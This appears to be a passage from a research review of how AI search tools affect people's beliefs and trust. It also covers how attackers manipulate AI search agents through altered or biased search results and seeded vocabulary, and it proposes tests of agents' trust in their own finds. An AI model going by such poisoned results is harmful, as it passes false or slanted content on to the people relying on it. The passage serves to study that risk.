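AI search tools do much of the searching and reading for people. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomized experiments in which such tools halved the time people needed for a task and reduced the number of queries they made. When the model was correct, people were about as accurate as with ordinary search. That condition is important because an attacker succeeds by making the model wrong.

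Citations may not help people notice unreliable answers. *The Rise of AI Search* describes another large experiment, in which adding links and citations to AI answers made people trust the answers more, even when the links were incorrect or invented. The paper's own analysis of 2.8 million search results found that AI search cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search.

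*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The experiment examined how people used the search engine and whether they visited linked sites, but not what they came to believe.

Leung and Urminsky found that AI tools' answers can reflect the bias in a user's question. When people read ChatGPT's answers to one-sided queries, their beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the query's slant, although the answers acknowledged the other side. An AI version of Microsoft's Bing inconsistently corrected for this by changing queries such as "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", and one-sided questions about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs. In a separate test with 793 people, instructing a chatbot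 to cover several perspectives changed people's beliefs without making its answers seem less useful.

### The same causes in AI agents

Biased results clearly affect AI models as well as people, as Luo and Chen showed with altered search results. The effect of order alone is less certain, because a result's position made little difference in tests by Chen and colleagues.

The evidence on biased questions is mixed. Commercial tools repeated more false content when a question used the attacker's vocabulary, but in the agenda-seeding study, the agents' own follow-up questions had no clear effect on how often the attacker's product came first. A stronger test would assign the agent's queries at random, as Leung and Urminsky did with people.

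No one has tested whether agents put extra trust in what they find themselves. Researchers could do so by giving one copy of a model the pages that another copy had found. If agents do trust their own finds more, the benefits of searching outweighed that effect in the matched comparison by Bi and colleagues.
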